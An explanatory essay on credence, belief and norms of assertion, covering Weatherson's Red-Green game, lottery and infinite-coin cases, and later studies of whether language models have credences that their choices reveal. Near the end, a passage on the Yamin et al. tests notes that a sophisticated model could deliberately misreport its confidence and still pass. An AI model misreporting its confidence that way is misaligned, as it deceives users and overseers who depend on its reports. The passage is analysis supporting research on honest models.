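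Green can be the only acceptable card for both Ada and Ben if they don't know that it is. Suppose Ada can't tell whether Ben knows that she will play green. If he does know, he might play red, so she plays green to be safe. Ben is unsure about Ada in the same way, so he plays green too. This fits Weatherson's claim that Ada and Ben can't both know, simply by reasoning about each other, that the other will play green. But the example doesn't show that either of them should have credence *one* that the other will play green, and in the two lopsided cases one player is free to play red.

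Hillas and Samet, developing an idea of Stalnaker's, avoid the circle by crossing out combinations of moves instead of single moves. In Rosa and Carl's game, they first cross out bottom-right. If Carl plays right, Rosa can't know that he will play left, so bottom is weakly dominated for her and does worse than top. They leave bottom-left, because Rosa might play bottom if she knew that Carl would play left. With bottom-right gone, Carl would play right only if he knew that Rosa was playing top. But then left would be better for him, so they also cross out top-right.

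In Red-Green, the same method rules out only the case in which both players play red. Ada might still play red, provided she knows that Ben will play green. So the spectator can't infer what Ada will do, even from common knowledge that neither player chooses a card they know to be weakly dominated. This helps Weatherson's second argument and makes the first seem more dependent on Uniqueness.

We could also try to avoid the circle with several levels of probability. If Ada's first-level credence that Ben will play green is one, but she gives his playing red a positive probability at the second level, she will prefer green. Adam Brandenburger, Amanda Friedenberg and Jerome Keisler took this approach to weak dominance in 2008. In their theory, a player can assume that an opponent is rational without ruling out that the opponent is irrational. They also found that, in models rich enough to include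 every belief the players might have, this assumption can usually hold to any finite depth ("Ada assumes that Ben assumes that Ada is rational", and so on) but not to every depth at once.

Weatherson's two arguments are therefore hard to combine. If being rational just means maximising expected winnings, it is easy to explain why nobody can know that Ada will play green, but hard to explain why anyone should have credence one that she will. If being rational also means avoiding weakly dominated moves, credence one seems more reasonable, but it is harder to explain why the spectator can't know what she will do.

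### A truth that Brian can't know

Weatherson, whose first name is Brian, compares the spectator's position to a puzzle about this sentence:

*Brian does not know that this sentence is true.*

If the sentence were false, Brian would know that it was true, and nobody can know a falsehood. So it must be true, which means Brian doesn't know it. Brian can follow this proof and become as confident as possible that the sentence is true, yet he can't know that it is. Perhaps the spectator's reasoning about Ada similarly leads to a conclusion that deserves the highest confidence but that nobody can come to know in this way. Weatherson doesn't rely on the example, because paradoxes of this sort are so hard to interpret.

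The example also casts doubt on the premise that people shouldn't believe what they know they can't know. We would normally say that someone who has just proved a sentence true believes it. If Brian reasonably believes this one, the premise is false and the spectator may believe that Ada will play green. Weatherson can reply that "belief" here means taking something as settled, as people do when they know it. But a Lockean who uses the word for something weaker, as Dorst does, has no reason to accept the premise. It seems sensible for the spectator to say, "I think Ada will play green."

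### Ruling out and conditionalising

Red-Green also raised a problem for Weatherson's own interest-relative theory. On the original version, Ada believes that Ben will play green if conditionalising on that proposition (updating on it in the standard Bayesian way) would not change her attitude to any question that interests her. Conditionalising on something that already has credence one changes nothing, so the theory, like the Lockean thesis, implied that Ada believes that Ben will play green.

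Weatherson's repair relies on an example from the philosopher Thony Gillies. I have lost two marbles, one red and one yellow, and I know that exactly one is in a box. I can sensibly say, "If the yellow one isn't in the box, the red one must be."

Suppose I have credence 1/2 that each marble is the one in the box. I have credence zero that the red one *must* be there, because I know that it might be the yellow one. By the usual definition, my conditional credence that the red one must be there, given that the yellow one isn't, is also zero:

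0 ÷ 1/2 = 0

So conditionalising can't explain why the remark makes sense. But if I cross out the possibility that the yellow marble is in the box, the red one is there in every remaining possibility, so it must be there. Weatherson concludes that we sometimes update by eliminating possibilities, and that this can change our views about what must or might be true in ways that conditionalising can't.

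Ada has credence one that Ben will play green, but she is also sure that he *might* play red. Conditionalising on his playing green doesn't change this. While his playing red remains possible, green is better than red, at least if weak dominance counts. If she eliminates every possibility in which he plays red, the two cards are equally good. Because eliminating those possibilities changes her answer to "Is green better than red?", she doesn't believe that Ben will play green.

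Weatherson admits it is hard to say exactly how this sort of updating works. The repair also assumes that Ada leaves open the possibility that Ben will play red. It explains what her lack of belief consists in, but the claim that she should lack the belief is supported only by the disputed arguments about the game.

### Leaving out a column

The repaired theory describes belief in terms of decision tables like the ones above. Each column stands for a possibility that a person takes seriously when deciding what to do. The person takes as given whatever is true in every column, as Sully did with the Red Sox's win in 2004.

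Suppose someone offers me $1 if the number of games the Detroit Tigers won in 1976 is not a multiple of 3, and I must pay $1 if it is. I have no idea how many games they won, so I would use this table:

| | Not a multiple of 3 | A multiple of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bet | Win $1 | Lose $1 |
| Decline it | $0 | $0 |

With a credence of 2/3 that I will win, the bet has an expected value of about 33 cents, so I should take it even though I don't believe I will win. Someone who believed that the number was not a multiple of 3 would also take it, but they could leave out the second column and see the offer as a free dollar.

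A person can also have the same credence in two propositions but believe only one of them. Weatherson describes someone who is exactly as confident that the Florida Marlins won baseball's World Series in 2003 as that a certain lottery ticket will lose. This person believes only that the Marlins won, because they would use the win as a premise in their reasoning, perhaps in counting how many times teams from the Marlins' league won in that decade, but wouldn't take it as given that the ticket will lose.

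The picture also explains why even a reasonable false belief is a mistake. Someone who leaves out a column that turns out to describe the actual world has worked from a faulty table, while someone who includes the column but gives it a tiny probability hasn't made that mistake.

On this account, giving a column probability zero is different from leaving it out of the table. Ada gives probability zero to Ben's playing red, but her table still has a column for it. That column makes no difference to expected values, but it does matter for weak dominance. Weatherson's earlier theory reduced belief to credences and preferences. The new one may not, because a person's credences and preferences may not determine which columns they use. Weatherson regards this as a drawback, but also as the deepest reason why the Lockean thesis is false.

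A spectator could have credence one that Ada will play green and still have a column in which she plays red. As with the dart, betting prices wouldn't show whether the spectator has that column, but a choice between two free tickets might. One ticket would pay $1 if Ada plays green, and the other would pay $1 whatever she plays.

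## What credence a flat assertion needs

Suppose a friend asks the spectator which card Ada will play. The spectator has credence one that Ada will play green, but it isn't obvious that "She'll play green" is a proper answer. Whether it is depends on the norm of assertion, the rule for when a person may say something flatly.

Two cases show the differences between the norms philosophers have proposed. In one, a speaker who knows only that one of 10,000 tickets won a fair lottery says "Your lottery ticket lost" before anyone has announced the result, with a credence of 0.9999. In the other, Nora says "This coin will land tails at some point" about the coin that a machine will toss forever, and her credence is one.

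### A high enough credence

The simplest norm permits people to assert anything in which they have a high enough credence. It fits well with the Lockean thesis, and it explains how people can say so much on good but imperfect evidence. It also doesn't make people blameworthy for bad luck. Someone who reads a timetable correctly and says "The train leaves at six" seems to have done nothing wrong, even if the company cancelled the train a minute earlier. Other philosophers excuse this speaker with a rule that requires justified belief. Smith (2022) points out that this rule is more lenient than one requiring knowledge, since most philosophers think knowledge involves justified belief.

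Lotteries are the standard objection to the idea that a claim's probability determines whether it can be asserted. Dudman, in *Probability and Assertion*, calls them a "knock-down blow" to that idea. Dudman knows that a ticket's chance of winning is tiny, but still rejects "My ticket won't win", because there would have been no point in buying a ticket that couldn't win. DeRose (1996), in *Knowledge, assertion and lotteries*, imagines a lottery with 20 million tickets, so the credence that a given ticket lost is 0.99999995. It sounds fine to say "It's probably a loser" or "It's all but certain that it's a loser", but not "It's a loser".

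We can't solve this by raising the threshold. DeRose's newspaper has several times printed a sports result with the two teams' scores swapped. A mistake like that is much more likely than a lottery win, yet a reader who is asked whether the Bulls won yesterday can just say, "Yes, they did." Suppose the paper gets one result in 10,000 wrong. The threshold must then be no higher than 0.9999 to allow the answer about the Bulls, but above 0.99999995 to forbid saying "It's a loser" about a lottery ticket.

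Something other than the level of credence must explain the difference. One common suggestion is that a reader learns the result from a correct report, whereas the owner of a losing ticket has the same evidence as the owner of the winning one. McKinnon (2013), in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Irrelevant Alternatives*, explains it instead by which alternatives are relevant. The theory is meant to forbid "My ticket lost" but allow "My car is in the driveway", although a thief might have taken the car.

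### Knowledge

Williamson's norm is that people should assert only what they know. This gives a simple explanation of why someone shouldn't flatly assert that a lottery ticket lost based only on the odds, since most philosophers think nobody can know it that way. The norm also explains why "I don't know" is a good excuse for not answering a question. If a likely answer were enough for assertion, someone with a good guess couldn't use that excuse.

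The best argument for the knowledge norm comes from Moorean sentences, named after G. E. Moore, such as "It's raining, but I don't know that it is". The sentence could easily be true, but it is very strange to say. Under the norm, a speaker would have to know both halves to assert it. But if the speaker knows that it is raining, the second half is false. So nobody can know the whole sentence, and nobody may assert it.

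On the usual view of lotteries, the norm forbids saying "Your ticket lost". *Lotteries, knowledge, and inconsistent belief* (2020) defends the minority view that people can know their ticket will lose, in which case the norm would permit them to say so. In the coin case, Williamson's character Indira is in Nora's position. It may be clear to Indira that she doesn't know tails will come up, even though she knows the chance of tails is one. The norm then permits her to say that the chance is one, but not that tails will come up.

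Weatherson isn't convinced that Moorean sentences are always improper. One reason is the sentence "Brian does not know that this sentence is true". Brian has proved this sentence, so it seems fine for him to assert it. If so, credence one can sometimes support an assertion without knowledge. But the sentence is about Brian's own knowledge, so we can learn little from it about assertions about coins or lottery tickets.

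### Certainty

"It's raining, but I'm not certain that it is" sounds about as bad as "It's raining, but I don't know that it is". If the second sentence shows that assertion requires knowledge, the first seems to show that it requires certainty. Jason Stanley defended a certainty norm in 2008, and Vollet (2020) defends a similar one.

Vollet answers the objection that we are certain of almost nothing by saying that the standard for certainty varies with context. Beddor, in *New Work for Certainty*, likewise argues that much of our everyday knowledge is certain in suitable contexts. So by ordinary standards, the person who read the timetable can be certain when the train leaves.

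The certainty norm forbids "Your ticket lost", since the speaker can't rule out that it won. Oddly, DeRose thinks it is all right to say "It's quite certain that it's a loser". Perhaps "quite certain" here just means "extremely probable", which is weaker than the certainty the norm requires.

Whether Nora is certain depends on which of the three kinds of certainty distinguished by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is meant. Psychological certainty is how sure a person is, and Nora might be completely sure that tails will eventually come up. A proposition is objectively certain only if it couldn't be false, and this one could be, because the coin could land heads forever. Epistemic certainty depends on the person's position, including their evidence. Nora's evidence doesn't exclude an endless run of heads, so on a strict standard she isn't epistemically certain either.

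A more relaxed standard might let a speaker ignore the possibility of an endless run of heads, as people ignore the possibility that a clock is slow. But it is hard to ignore that possibility while saying that the coin will land tails *at some point*, because an endless run of heads is the only way the sentence could be false.

The coin example also shows how a norm requiring certainty differs from one requiring credence one. If credence one means an ordinary probability of one, the credence-one norm permits Nora's sentence and forbids "Your ticket lost". Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) discuss the two norms together in *Assertion is Weak* because the difference rarely matters for everyday sentences.

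### Saying what you think

Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016), in *Belief is weak*, argue that the everyday notion of belief is undemanding, and that assertion requires more. Suppose Miriam has one of the 2,000 tickets in a lottery. We can say "I think Miriam will lose, but I don't know she'll lose", but the sentence sounds wrong without "I think". *Strong belief is ordinary* replies that English also has everyday expressions for a stronger kind of belief.

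Mandelkern and Dorst agree that belief is weak, but think that assertion is just as weak. In one of their examples, Liam knows that John is bringing takeaway to dinner, and gives a probability of 55 per cent to Indian food, 25 per cent to Chinese, 15 per cent to Thai and 5 per cent to Italian. When someone asks what John will bring, Liam says, "He'll bring Indian," which seems an ordinary thing to say. In another, 98 people have accepted an invitation and the host says that 98 guests are coming. Even if each guest is 99 per cent likely to come, independently of the others, the probability that they all will is only about 37 per cent.

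A speaker's credence can be lower still. If Claire has 500 of the 2,000 lottery tickets and 1,500 other people have one each, Mandelkern and Dorst think it is fine to answer "Who do you think is going to win?" with "It'll be Claire", although her chance is only 1/4. They also point out that the normal way to prompt a flat assertion is to ask "What do you think will happen?" rather than "What are you certain will happen?"

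On their view, people should say what they believe about the question under discussion, and belief involves a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. Liam could have been certain of being right if he had said only that John would bring *something*, but that would not have helped anyone choose the wine.

Mandelkern and Dorst still have to explain why Moorean sentences sound bad. Their main example is a game show contestant who doesn't know when the Seven Years' War started. The host makes the contestant guess, and the contestant says, "The war started in 1760." According to Mandelkern and Dorst, the contestant can acceptably say this or admit to not knowing, but can't acceptably say, "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did." The knowledge norm can't explain the contrast, because it also forbids the guess.

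They suggest that speakers have to act as if they were absolutely certain *while making* an assertion, whether or not they are. They compare this with orders. "Close the door! I don't know if you will" is also odd, though people often give orders without knowing that anyone will obey. But they admit they can't explain why there should be such a rule, and are open to other explanations.

Some defenders of the knowledge norm reject the example. They think the contestant should say "My guess is 1760", and that the flat answer is acceptable only because everyone already knows it is a guess. One could also say that guesses and predictions aren't really assertions. Mandelkern and Dorst reply that we would then need a way to identify real assertions without already assuming that they require knowledge.

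Their view permits both of our sentences if the speaker believes them. But they allow for stricter standards in some settings, such as a courtroom, which may be why "Your ticket lost" sounds worse than "You're not going to win". A friend can say "You're not going to win" to stop someone from spending their savings on tickets, and nobody will think the friend has seen the result. But someone who says "Your ticket lost" after the draw sounds as if they have seen it, and the owner may throw the ticket away.

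| Norm | "Your ticket lost" | "This coin will land tails at some point" |
|---|---|---|
| Credence above a threshold below one | Permitted in a large enough lottery | Permitted |
| Credence one | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Knowledge | Forbidden on the usual view of lotteries | Forbidden if Nora, like Indira, doesn't know it |
| Certainty | Forbidden | Forbidden unless she may ignore an endless run of heads |
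| Weak belief | Permitted if the speaker thinks so | Permitted if Nora thinks so |

Credence one therefore settles the matter only on the first two norms, and those norms seem to leave something out. Suppose Nora watches the first toss, and it lands tails. She can now say flatly that the coin lands tails at some point, and if asked how she knows, she can say she saw it. Before the toss she could only have cited a probability. Her position has improved, even though her credence was one both before and after the toss.

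### "Would you bet on it?"

People often challenge an assertion by asking whether the speaker would bet on it. Mandelkern and Dorst notice that "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life that she lost" sounds bad, much like other Moorean sentences. If we explained this the way the knowledge norm explains those sentences, it would follow that people may assert only what they would bet their lives on. That is absurd, because people may say where they parked the car even though hardly anyone would bet their life on it.

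Refusing a bet is stronger evidence against an assertion when the possible loss is small relative to the prize. Suppose the norm requires a credence of 0.95, and Tom says that a shop is open on Sundays. A friend offers him a bet that wins him £1 if he is right and loses him £3 if he is wrong, so the break-even credence is 0.75. If Tom refuses because he doubts that the shop is open, his credence is below 0.75, and he shouldn't have made the assertion. But if he stands to lose £999 for the same £1 prize, the break-even credence is 0.999. He could refuse that bet with a credence of 0.99, which is more than enough for the assertion. Refusing a bet therefore counts against an assertion only if the break-even credence is no higher than the credence the norm requires.

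The other norms are harder to test with bets. On the weak view, someone can properly say "It'll be Claire" with a credence of 1/4 and refuse to bet on her at even odds. A better test would be to offer the speaker a free ticket that pays $10 if the person they pick wins, and see whether they pick Claire. On the knowledge norm, a willingness to bet isn't enough. The person who says "Your ticket lost" should be willing to risk £100 to win £1, since the break-even credence is only about 0.99. Nora should accept any bet on tails with a possible gain and a finite possible loss. But that doesn't mean either of them knows that what they say is true.

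### Nuts in the salad

Weatherson gives an example in which nobody mentions betting or belief. One parent tastes a salad the other bought and asks whether it has nuts in it. The other says "No" and suggests that the nutty taste comes from the beans. The first parent then proposes packing the salad for their child's lunch the next day. The parent who said "No" now wants to check, because the preschool is strict about nuts and another child might have an allergy.

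This parent has in effect refused a bet. Suppose their credence that the salad has no nuts is 0.98 throughout. If packing it would save one unit of trouble, and sending nuts to the preschool would be 500 times as bad, the break-even credence is 500/501, or about 0.998. Since 0.98 is below that, it makes sense to check the label. At dinner, hardly anything depended on the answer, so 0.98 was high enough for a flat "No".

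As with Stella's bet, Weatherson thinks the parent rationally loses the belief that there are no nuts, while Ross and Schroeder would say the parent keeps it. Either way, the parent doesn't need to apologise for saying "No".

The parent's "No" would have been improper if the parent had known nothing about the ingredients and had said it just to end the conversation. The proposal about lunch would then have exposed a doubt the parent already had at dinner. "I don't think so, but let me check" would no longer be an honest reply, and the parent ought to say, "Actually, I have no idea." The original answer would also have been improper if the question had been whether the salad was safe for a child with a nut allergy. So whether a flat answer is proper depends partly on what the speaker could expect the hearer to do with it.

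This suggests that when a speaker refuses a bet on what they asserted, the assertion was improper if their reason for refusing was already a reason not to assert it, given the stakes at the time. If the reason comes only from the new stakes, the speaker can stand by what they said. They may still need to stop the hearer from relying on it, as the parent does by speaking up before anyone packs the lunch.

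Richard Holton thinks people can sensibly keep a belief without reconsidering it every time contrary evidence turns up. Weatherson agrees, but only if checking would take a lot of effort and being wrong wouldn't be too bad. Here the label is easy to read and a mistake could be terrible, which is another reason for the parent to check. Once the parent has reopened the question, their earlier "No" isn't evidence that the salad is free of nuts.

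The same certainty norm can apply to both the parent's words and actions. Beddor argues in *Certainty in Action* that people may rely on a proposition in deciding what to do if and only if it is epistemically certain. If the standard for certainty rises with the stakes, the parent could have been certain enough to say "No" at dinner but not certain enough to pack the lunch.

Mandelkern and Dorst doubt that shifting standards can rescue the certainty norm in general. If mentioning certainty always raised the standard, it would rise halfway through "It's raining, but I'm not absolutely certain", and the sentence would sound fine, which it doesn't. They also describe Susanne, who says that her car is around the corner and, when asked whether she is absolutely certain, replies, "No, of course not. Still, I stand by what I said." She couldn't stand by it in the same way if she had admitted that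 she didn't think it was true. This is good evidence that assertion is more closely tied to belief than to complete certainty, although it doesn't establish how strong that belief has to be.

### Probability one and what cannot fail

Before the first toss, Nora could say any of these:

- The coin will land tails at some point.
- The probability that the coin will land tails at some point is one.
- The coin cannot fail to land tails at some point.

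Here "cannot fail" means that nothing Nora knows leaves open an endless run of heads. The three statements differ in when they are true:

| Statement before the first toss | If tails comes up | If heads comes up forever |
|---|---|---|
| The coin will land tails | True | False |
| The probability of tails is one | True | True |
| The coin cannot fail to land tails | False | False |

The statement about probability is true even if the coin never lands tails, so Williamson thinks Indira, like Lottie, would have made no mistake in that case, while someone who had said "It will land tails" would have been wrong. Someone who had said that it couldn't fail to land tails would have been wrong even if it landed tails on the first toss, because before that toss they couldn't rule out an endless run of heads.

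The proposition that the coin will either land tails at some point or land heads forever has probability one and cannot fail. A $1 ticket on it is the sure dollar that Nora prefers to the tails ticket. She therefore ranks two propositions differently even though both have probability one, because the one about tails can fail. Once she has seen tails, neither can fail, and she no longer has any reason to prefer the sure dollar.

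Everyday language makes these statements easy to confuse. Williamson distinguishes "Probably she is in Spain" from "It is probable that she is in Spain". The first is a tentative assertion that she is in Spain, so it is mistaken if she is in France. The second is a flat assertion about the probability, and can be true wherever she is. Likewise, "Almost certainly, it will land tails" is naturally a cautious assertion that the coin will land tails, and would be false if it never did. "The probability that it will land tails is one" is a flat assertion about the probability.

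Nora knows the probability, so she can state it flatly even under the knowledge norm. The spectator can likewise tell the friend that the probability of Ada playing green is one, if Weatherson's argument for that credence is right. If the friend then asks, "So she'll play green?", the probability alone doesn't settle whether the spectator should say yes, unless the norm of assertion depends only on credence.

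## Whether a language model has credences that its choices reveal

The puzzles about Nora and the spectator assume that both have credences, but a language model might have none. Researchers still often report how confident a model is in some claim. They have several ways of getting this figure, which can give different results for the same model.

A language model produces text in pieces called tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and a program draws one at random according to those probabilities.

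### Five places to look

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, use the example that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*. A model's credence in this claim might be any of the following:

- the token probability of "True" when we ask whether the claim is true or false
- how often the model answers "David Fincher" if we ask a hundred times who directed the film
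- the model's stated confidence
- some quantity among its activations, the numbers it computes internally on the way to an answer
- the number that best explains its choices when something depends on the claim

Token probabilities are precise, but they belong to tokens, and credences belong to propositions. A model can agree that Fincher directed the film with "Yes", "Sure" or "Absolutely", so we would have to add up the probabilities of all such tokens. Some probability also goes to irrelevant tokens like "triangle", so we might divide by the total for yes and no:

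credence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

One way to estimate a model's credence is to divide the total probability of the yes tokens by the combined probability of the yes and no tokens. If the yes tokens have a total probability of 0.7 and the no tokens 0.1, the estimate is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. But the remaining 0.2 might include 0.12 for "probably", which is also a good answer to the question, and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 70 per cent probability of "Yes" with a 12 per cent probability of "probably". The figures also change if we ask "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" instead of "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?"

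The frequency of an answer depends on a setting called the temperature, which the user chooses. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely, and raising it does the reverse. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model answers "Yes" 80 per cent of the time and "No" 20 per cent of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 16 to 1, so the model now answers "Yes" about 94 per cent of the time. It would be strange if this change had made the model more confident that Fincher directed the film. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature at which the developer trained the model, usually 1, but they still see no positive reason to think that these frequencies track credences. In people they clearly don't, since someone with a credence of 0.8 that Fincher directed the film would answer "Yes" every time, not 80 per cent of the time.

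A model's token probabilities are closely related to how often it picks each option, so the two can't serve as independent checks on each other. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, consider the token that settles which option a model picks. They prove that an option's probability at that token, averaged over many runs, equals how often the model picks that option, as long as the program draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. They call the probability "model belief" but take no position on whether models believe anything.

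A model's stated confidence is also randomly sampled. A model that answers "95 per cent" might have answered "90 per cent" on another run, so no single answer can simply be its credence. A hundred answers clustered around 95 seem like better evidence, but the model learned from text in which people state their confidence, and it might only be imitating how a well-informed person would answer.

These measures can give very different results. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked the open model Qwen3.8-27B whether a given label applied to a short text, and separately whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1. The model's stated probabilities missed this by 0.122 on average, and its token probabilities by 0.293. In 196 of 480 pairs, the token probabilities favoured "no" for both the statement and its negation. Anyone who claims to know this model's credences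 therefore has to explain which measure they are using and why.

### What researchers mean when they attribute credences

Keeling and Street defend three claims about this practice. One is that when scientists say a model is 75 per cent confident, they are usually trying to state a fact about the model, not using shorthand for its token probabilities. Many of these scientists want to build honest models, and they distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated expert. That distinction would make no sense if they thought models had no confidence to report.

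Keeling and Street think it is plausible that language models have credences, but they find the evidence inconclusive. If a model can find its way around a simulated building and describe the layout, degrees of confidence about the building would help explain this ability. But the model might instead rely on statistical patterns in language that don't amount to confidence in anything.

The remaining claim is that even if models have credences, the usual measurement methods may not detect them, in which case most of the figures that researchers report would be false.

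All of this assumes that credences are real mental states that help to cause behaviour. The main alternative is behaviourism about credences, which treats them as just a mathematical summary of an agent's choices. Keeling and Street think that scientists can't mean credences in this sense, because they support their claims with reports and answer frequencies instead of consistent choices. That was a fair description of the field in 2024, but researchers have since collected a good deal of evidence about choices. Behaviourists can use this evidence, and people who think of credences as inner states can treat it as a clue to those states.

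### Information that a model uses

We can learn about people's credences by offering them bets, but Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that this works with language models. We can tell a model that it will receive a dollar if it is right, but it can't receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. The same problem applies to proper scoring rules, which reward people for reporting their actual credences.

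Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend looking inside the model. A *probe* is a small program that predicts whether a sentence is true from the model's activations as it processes that sentence. Probes often do better than chance, so the activations carry some information about truth. That isn't enough for belief, because the model might not use the information. Similarly, an oven might contain an accurate thermometer that isn't connected to the heating element and so has no effect on the cooking.

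"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" proposes four requirements for a belief-like representation. It should be accurate, its parts should cohere with one another, it should work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its text. A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree. The last requirement matters most here, because if a model didn't use the representation, there would be no reason to expect its choices to reveal its credences.

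In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind changed a model's activations to test whether it uses its internal confidence signals. The model abstained from answering less often when they strengthened these signals and more often when they weakened them. This is good evidence that models use some internal signal of confidence. It doesn't establish that the signal matches the percentage a model gives when asked, which is the figure most users see.

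### Whether the stated probability explains the action

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, turn the requirement of use into two tests that need no access to a model's activations. They give a model the same evidence in separate conversations, asking for a probability in one and a decision in the other. They then check whether someone whose credence was the stated probability could have made those decisions.

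The *sufficiency test* checks whether the stated probability includes everything the model knows about the outcome that affects its decision. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent probability of having a disease, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 40 of the patients. If its decisions reflect nothing about the disease beyond the 30 per cent, about 12 of those 40 should have it. If 20 of them do, the model's decisions used information about who has the disease that its stated probabilities left out.

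In symbols, let *p* be the stated probability, *a* the action, and θ the outcome, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. The test requires that

Pr(θ = 1 | *p*, *a*) = Pr(θ = 1 | *p*)

Once we know the stated probability, learning the action shouldn't change our estimate of how likely the patient is to have the disease. The stated probability doesn't have to be accurate. If 60 of the 100 patients had the disease, the model would be badly calibrated, but it could still pass.

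An agent that states random numbers and acts at random would pass this test too, so Yamin and colleagues add a *monotonicity test*. As the stated probability of disease rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are better if the patient has the disease. With two actions, the model should diagnose the disease at least as often when it states 60 per cent as when it states 40 per cent.

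The models in the experiment had three options, because they could also decline to make a diagnosis. For each action *a*, let *d*ₐ be how much more valuable the action is if the patient has the disease than if not, and let *q*ₐ(*p*) be how often the model chooses it when it states *p*. Then for any two stated probabilities with *p* < *p*′, the test requires that

Σ *q*ₐ(*p*) *d*ₐ ≤ Σ *q*ₐ(*p*′) *d*ₐ

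where each sum covers all three actions. Nobody knows how valuable a model finds each action, so the researchers look for any set of values that would make its choices fit. A model fails only if no such values exist.

An agent can pass both tests even if it chooses somewhat randomly or tends to stick to a default. Yamin and colleagues prove that a pattern of reports and actions passes both tests if and only if it could have come from a loosely rational agent of this kind whose credences match its reports.

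The four tasks were to diagnose structural heart disease, diabetes, the condition behind a child's fever, and the condition behind a child's crying. The heart and diabetes cases came from real patient data, and the children's cases came from statistical models that a paediatric expert had built. The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, with five repetitions. Counting the two versions of GPT-5 as separate models gives 16 model-task pairs.

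All 16 pairs failed the sufficiency test. To see how much this mattered, the researchers predicted each patient's condition from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the action together. The table shows how much the action reduced the prediction error on average, and on how many tasks each model clearly passed the monotonicity test.

| Model | Average reduction in error from knowing the action | Clear passes on monotonicity |
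|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

For the stronger models, knowing the action mostly added little to the predictions, and in four of their twelve pairs it didn't improve them at all. The exception was heart disease, where knowing the action reduced the error by 10 to 22 per cent for every model. Nine pairs clearly passed the monotonicity test, six were inconclusive, and one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, clearly failed. No model clearly passed on diabetes.

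A model can fail sufficiency without hiding anything. Suppose its credence is 0.34 for one patient and 0.26 for another, and it rounds both to 30 per cent. If it diagnoses only the first patient, its action reflects a difference that the rounded number leaves out. A person who gave round figures would fail for the same reason. Random variation in the stated number would have a similar effect.

A model can also pass both tests while misreporting its confidence, so passing them is weaker evidence of honesty than it may seem. Suppose a model always states half of its credence and diagnoses a disease when its credence is above 0.4, which is when it states more than 20 per cent. Its action adds no information, because we can work out its credence exactly from the number it states, and it makes more diagnoses as that number rises.

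An observer who trusted the reports would only be wrong about the model's values. Diagnosing at a credence of 0.2 makes sense for an agent that considers a missed disease four times as bad as a false alarm, while diagnosing at 0.4 makes sense for one that considers it one and a half times as bad. This is Ramsey's problem of separating belief from desire. Because the tests don't depend on assumptions about what a model values, they can't distinguish a false report from an unusual set of values. As Yamin and colleagues acknowledge, a sophisticated agent could also deliberately misreport its credences and still pass.

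### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

A natural next step is to tell the model the stakes, as Smolin and Wilder (2026) do in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They also treat every answer, including a stated probability, as an imperfect sign of an underlying degree of belief. (Bryan Wilder worked on both studies.) If a model acts as if it has a credence in a proposition, a single number should let us predict its answers to many different questions about that proposition.

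They used three kinds of cases, with 500 of each:

- Does this patient have chronic kidney disease?
- Is this player secretly a werewolf? (In the game Werewolf, players try to work out who has that role.)
- Will one version of a social science survey experiment produce a higher average result than another?

For each case, a model received 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the proposition was, to be answered with a number, a phrase such as "somewhat likely", or a range. The other 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to screen the patient.

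Their statistical model gives each case a hidden degree of belief *z* between 0 and 1. It assumes that the log odds of a yes decision rise in a straight line with the log odds of *z*:

log odds of yes = α + β × ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)), with β above zero

The values of α and β depend on the prompt. Together they determine the value of *z* at which the language model is equally likely to decide either way, and β also determines how abruptly its decisions change around that value. For example, if β is 2 and α is about 2.77, the model screens about 17 per cent of the patients for whom *z* is 0.1, half of those for whom it is 0.2, and 80 per cent of those for whom it is a third.

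Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from a model's three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the answers. They measured how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, which guessing would do half the time. For the most capable models, the predictions did so 80 to 95 per cent of the time and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Using two hidden numbers for each case instead of one made no detectable difference.

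The stated probability alone predicted nearly as well as all the other answers combined. For the best models, its improvement over guessing was more than 90 per cent of theirs. This counts in favour of stated confidence, which Keeling and Street had good reason to distrust in 2024.

Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets, which can be used to check whether the stated number also has the right size. In one prompt, the model might be instructed to screen a patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent. In another, missing the disease is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. In a third, the model can take a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. The threshold is 20 per cent in all three, so an agent that maximises expected value should give the same answer to each.

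| Probability threshold | Cost of a missed case, relative to a false alarm | Bet on the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 times | Win 2, lose 1 |
| 20% | 4 times | Win 4, lose 1 |
| 10% | 9 times | Win 9, lose 1 |
| 5% | 19 times | Win 19, lose 1 |

GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the nine models, switched close to the right thresholds however the researchers presented the problem. Weaker models such as Gemma 3 4B were often far off, and the wording affected their decisions. They tended to need more confidence to recommend a bet than to make an equivalent decision. This could be something like risk aversion, or they might just associate the word "bet" with caution.

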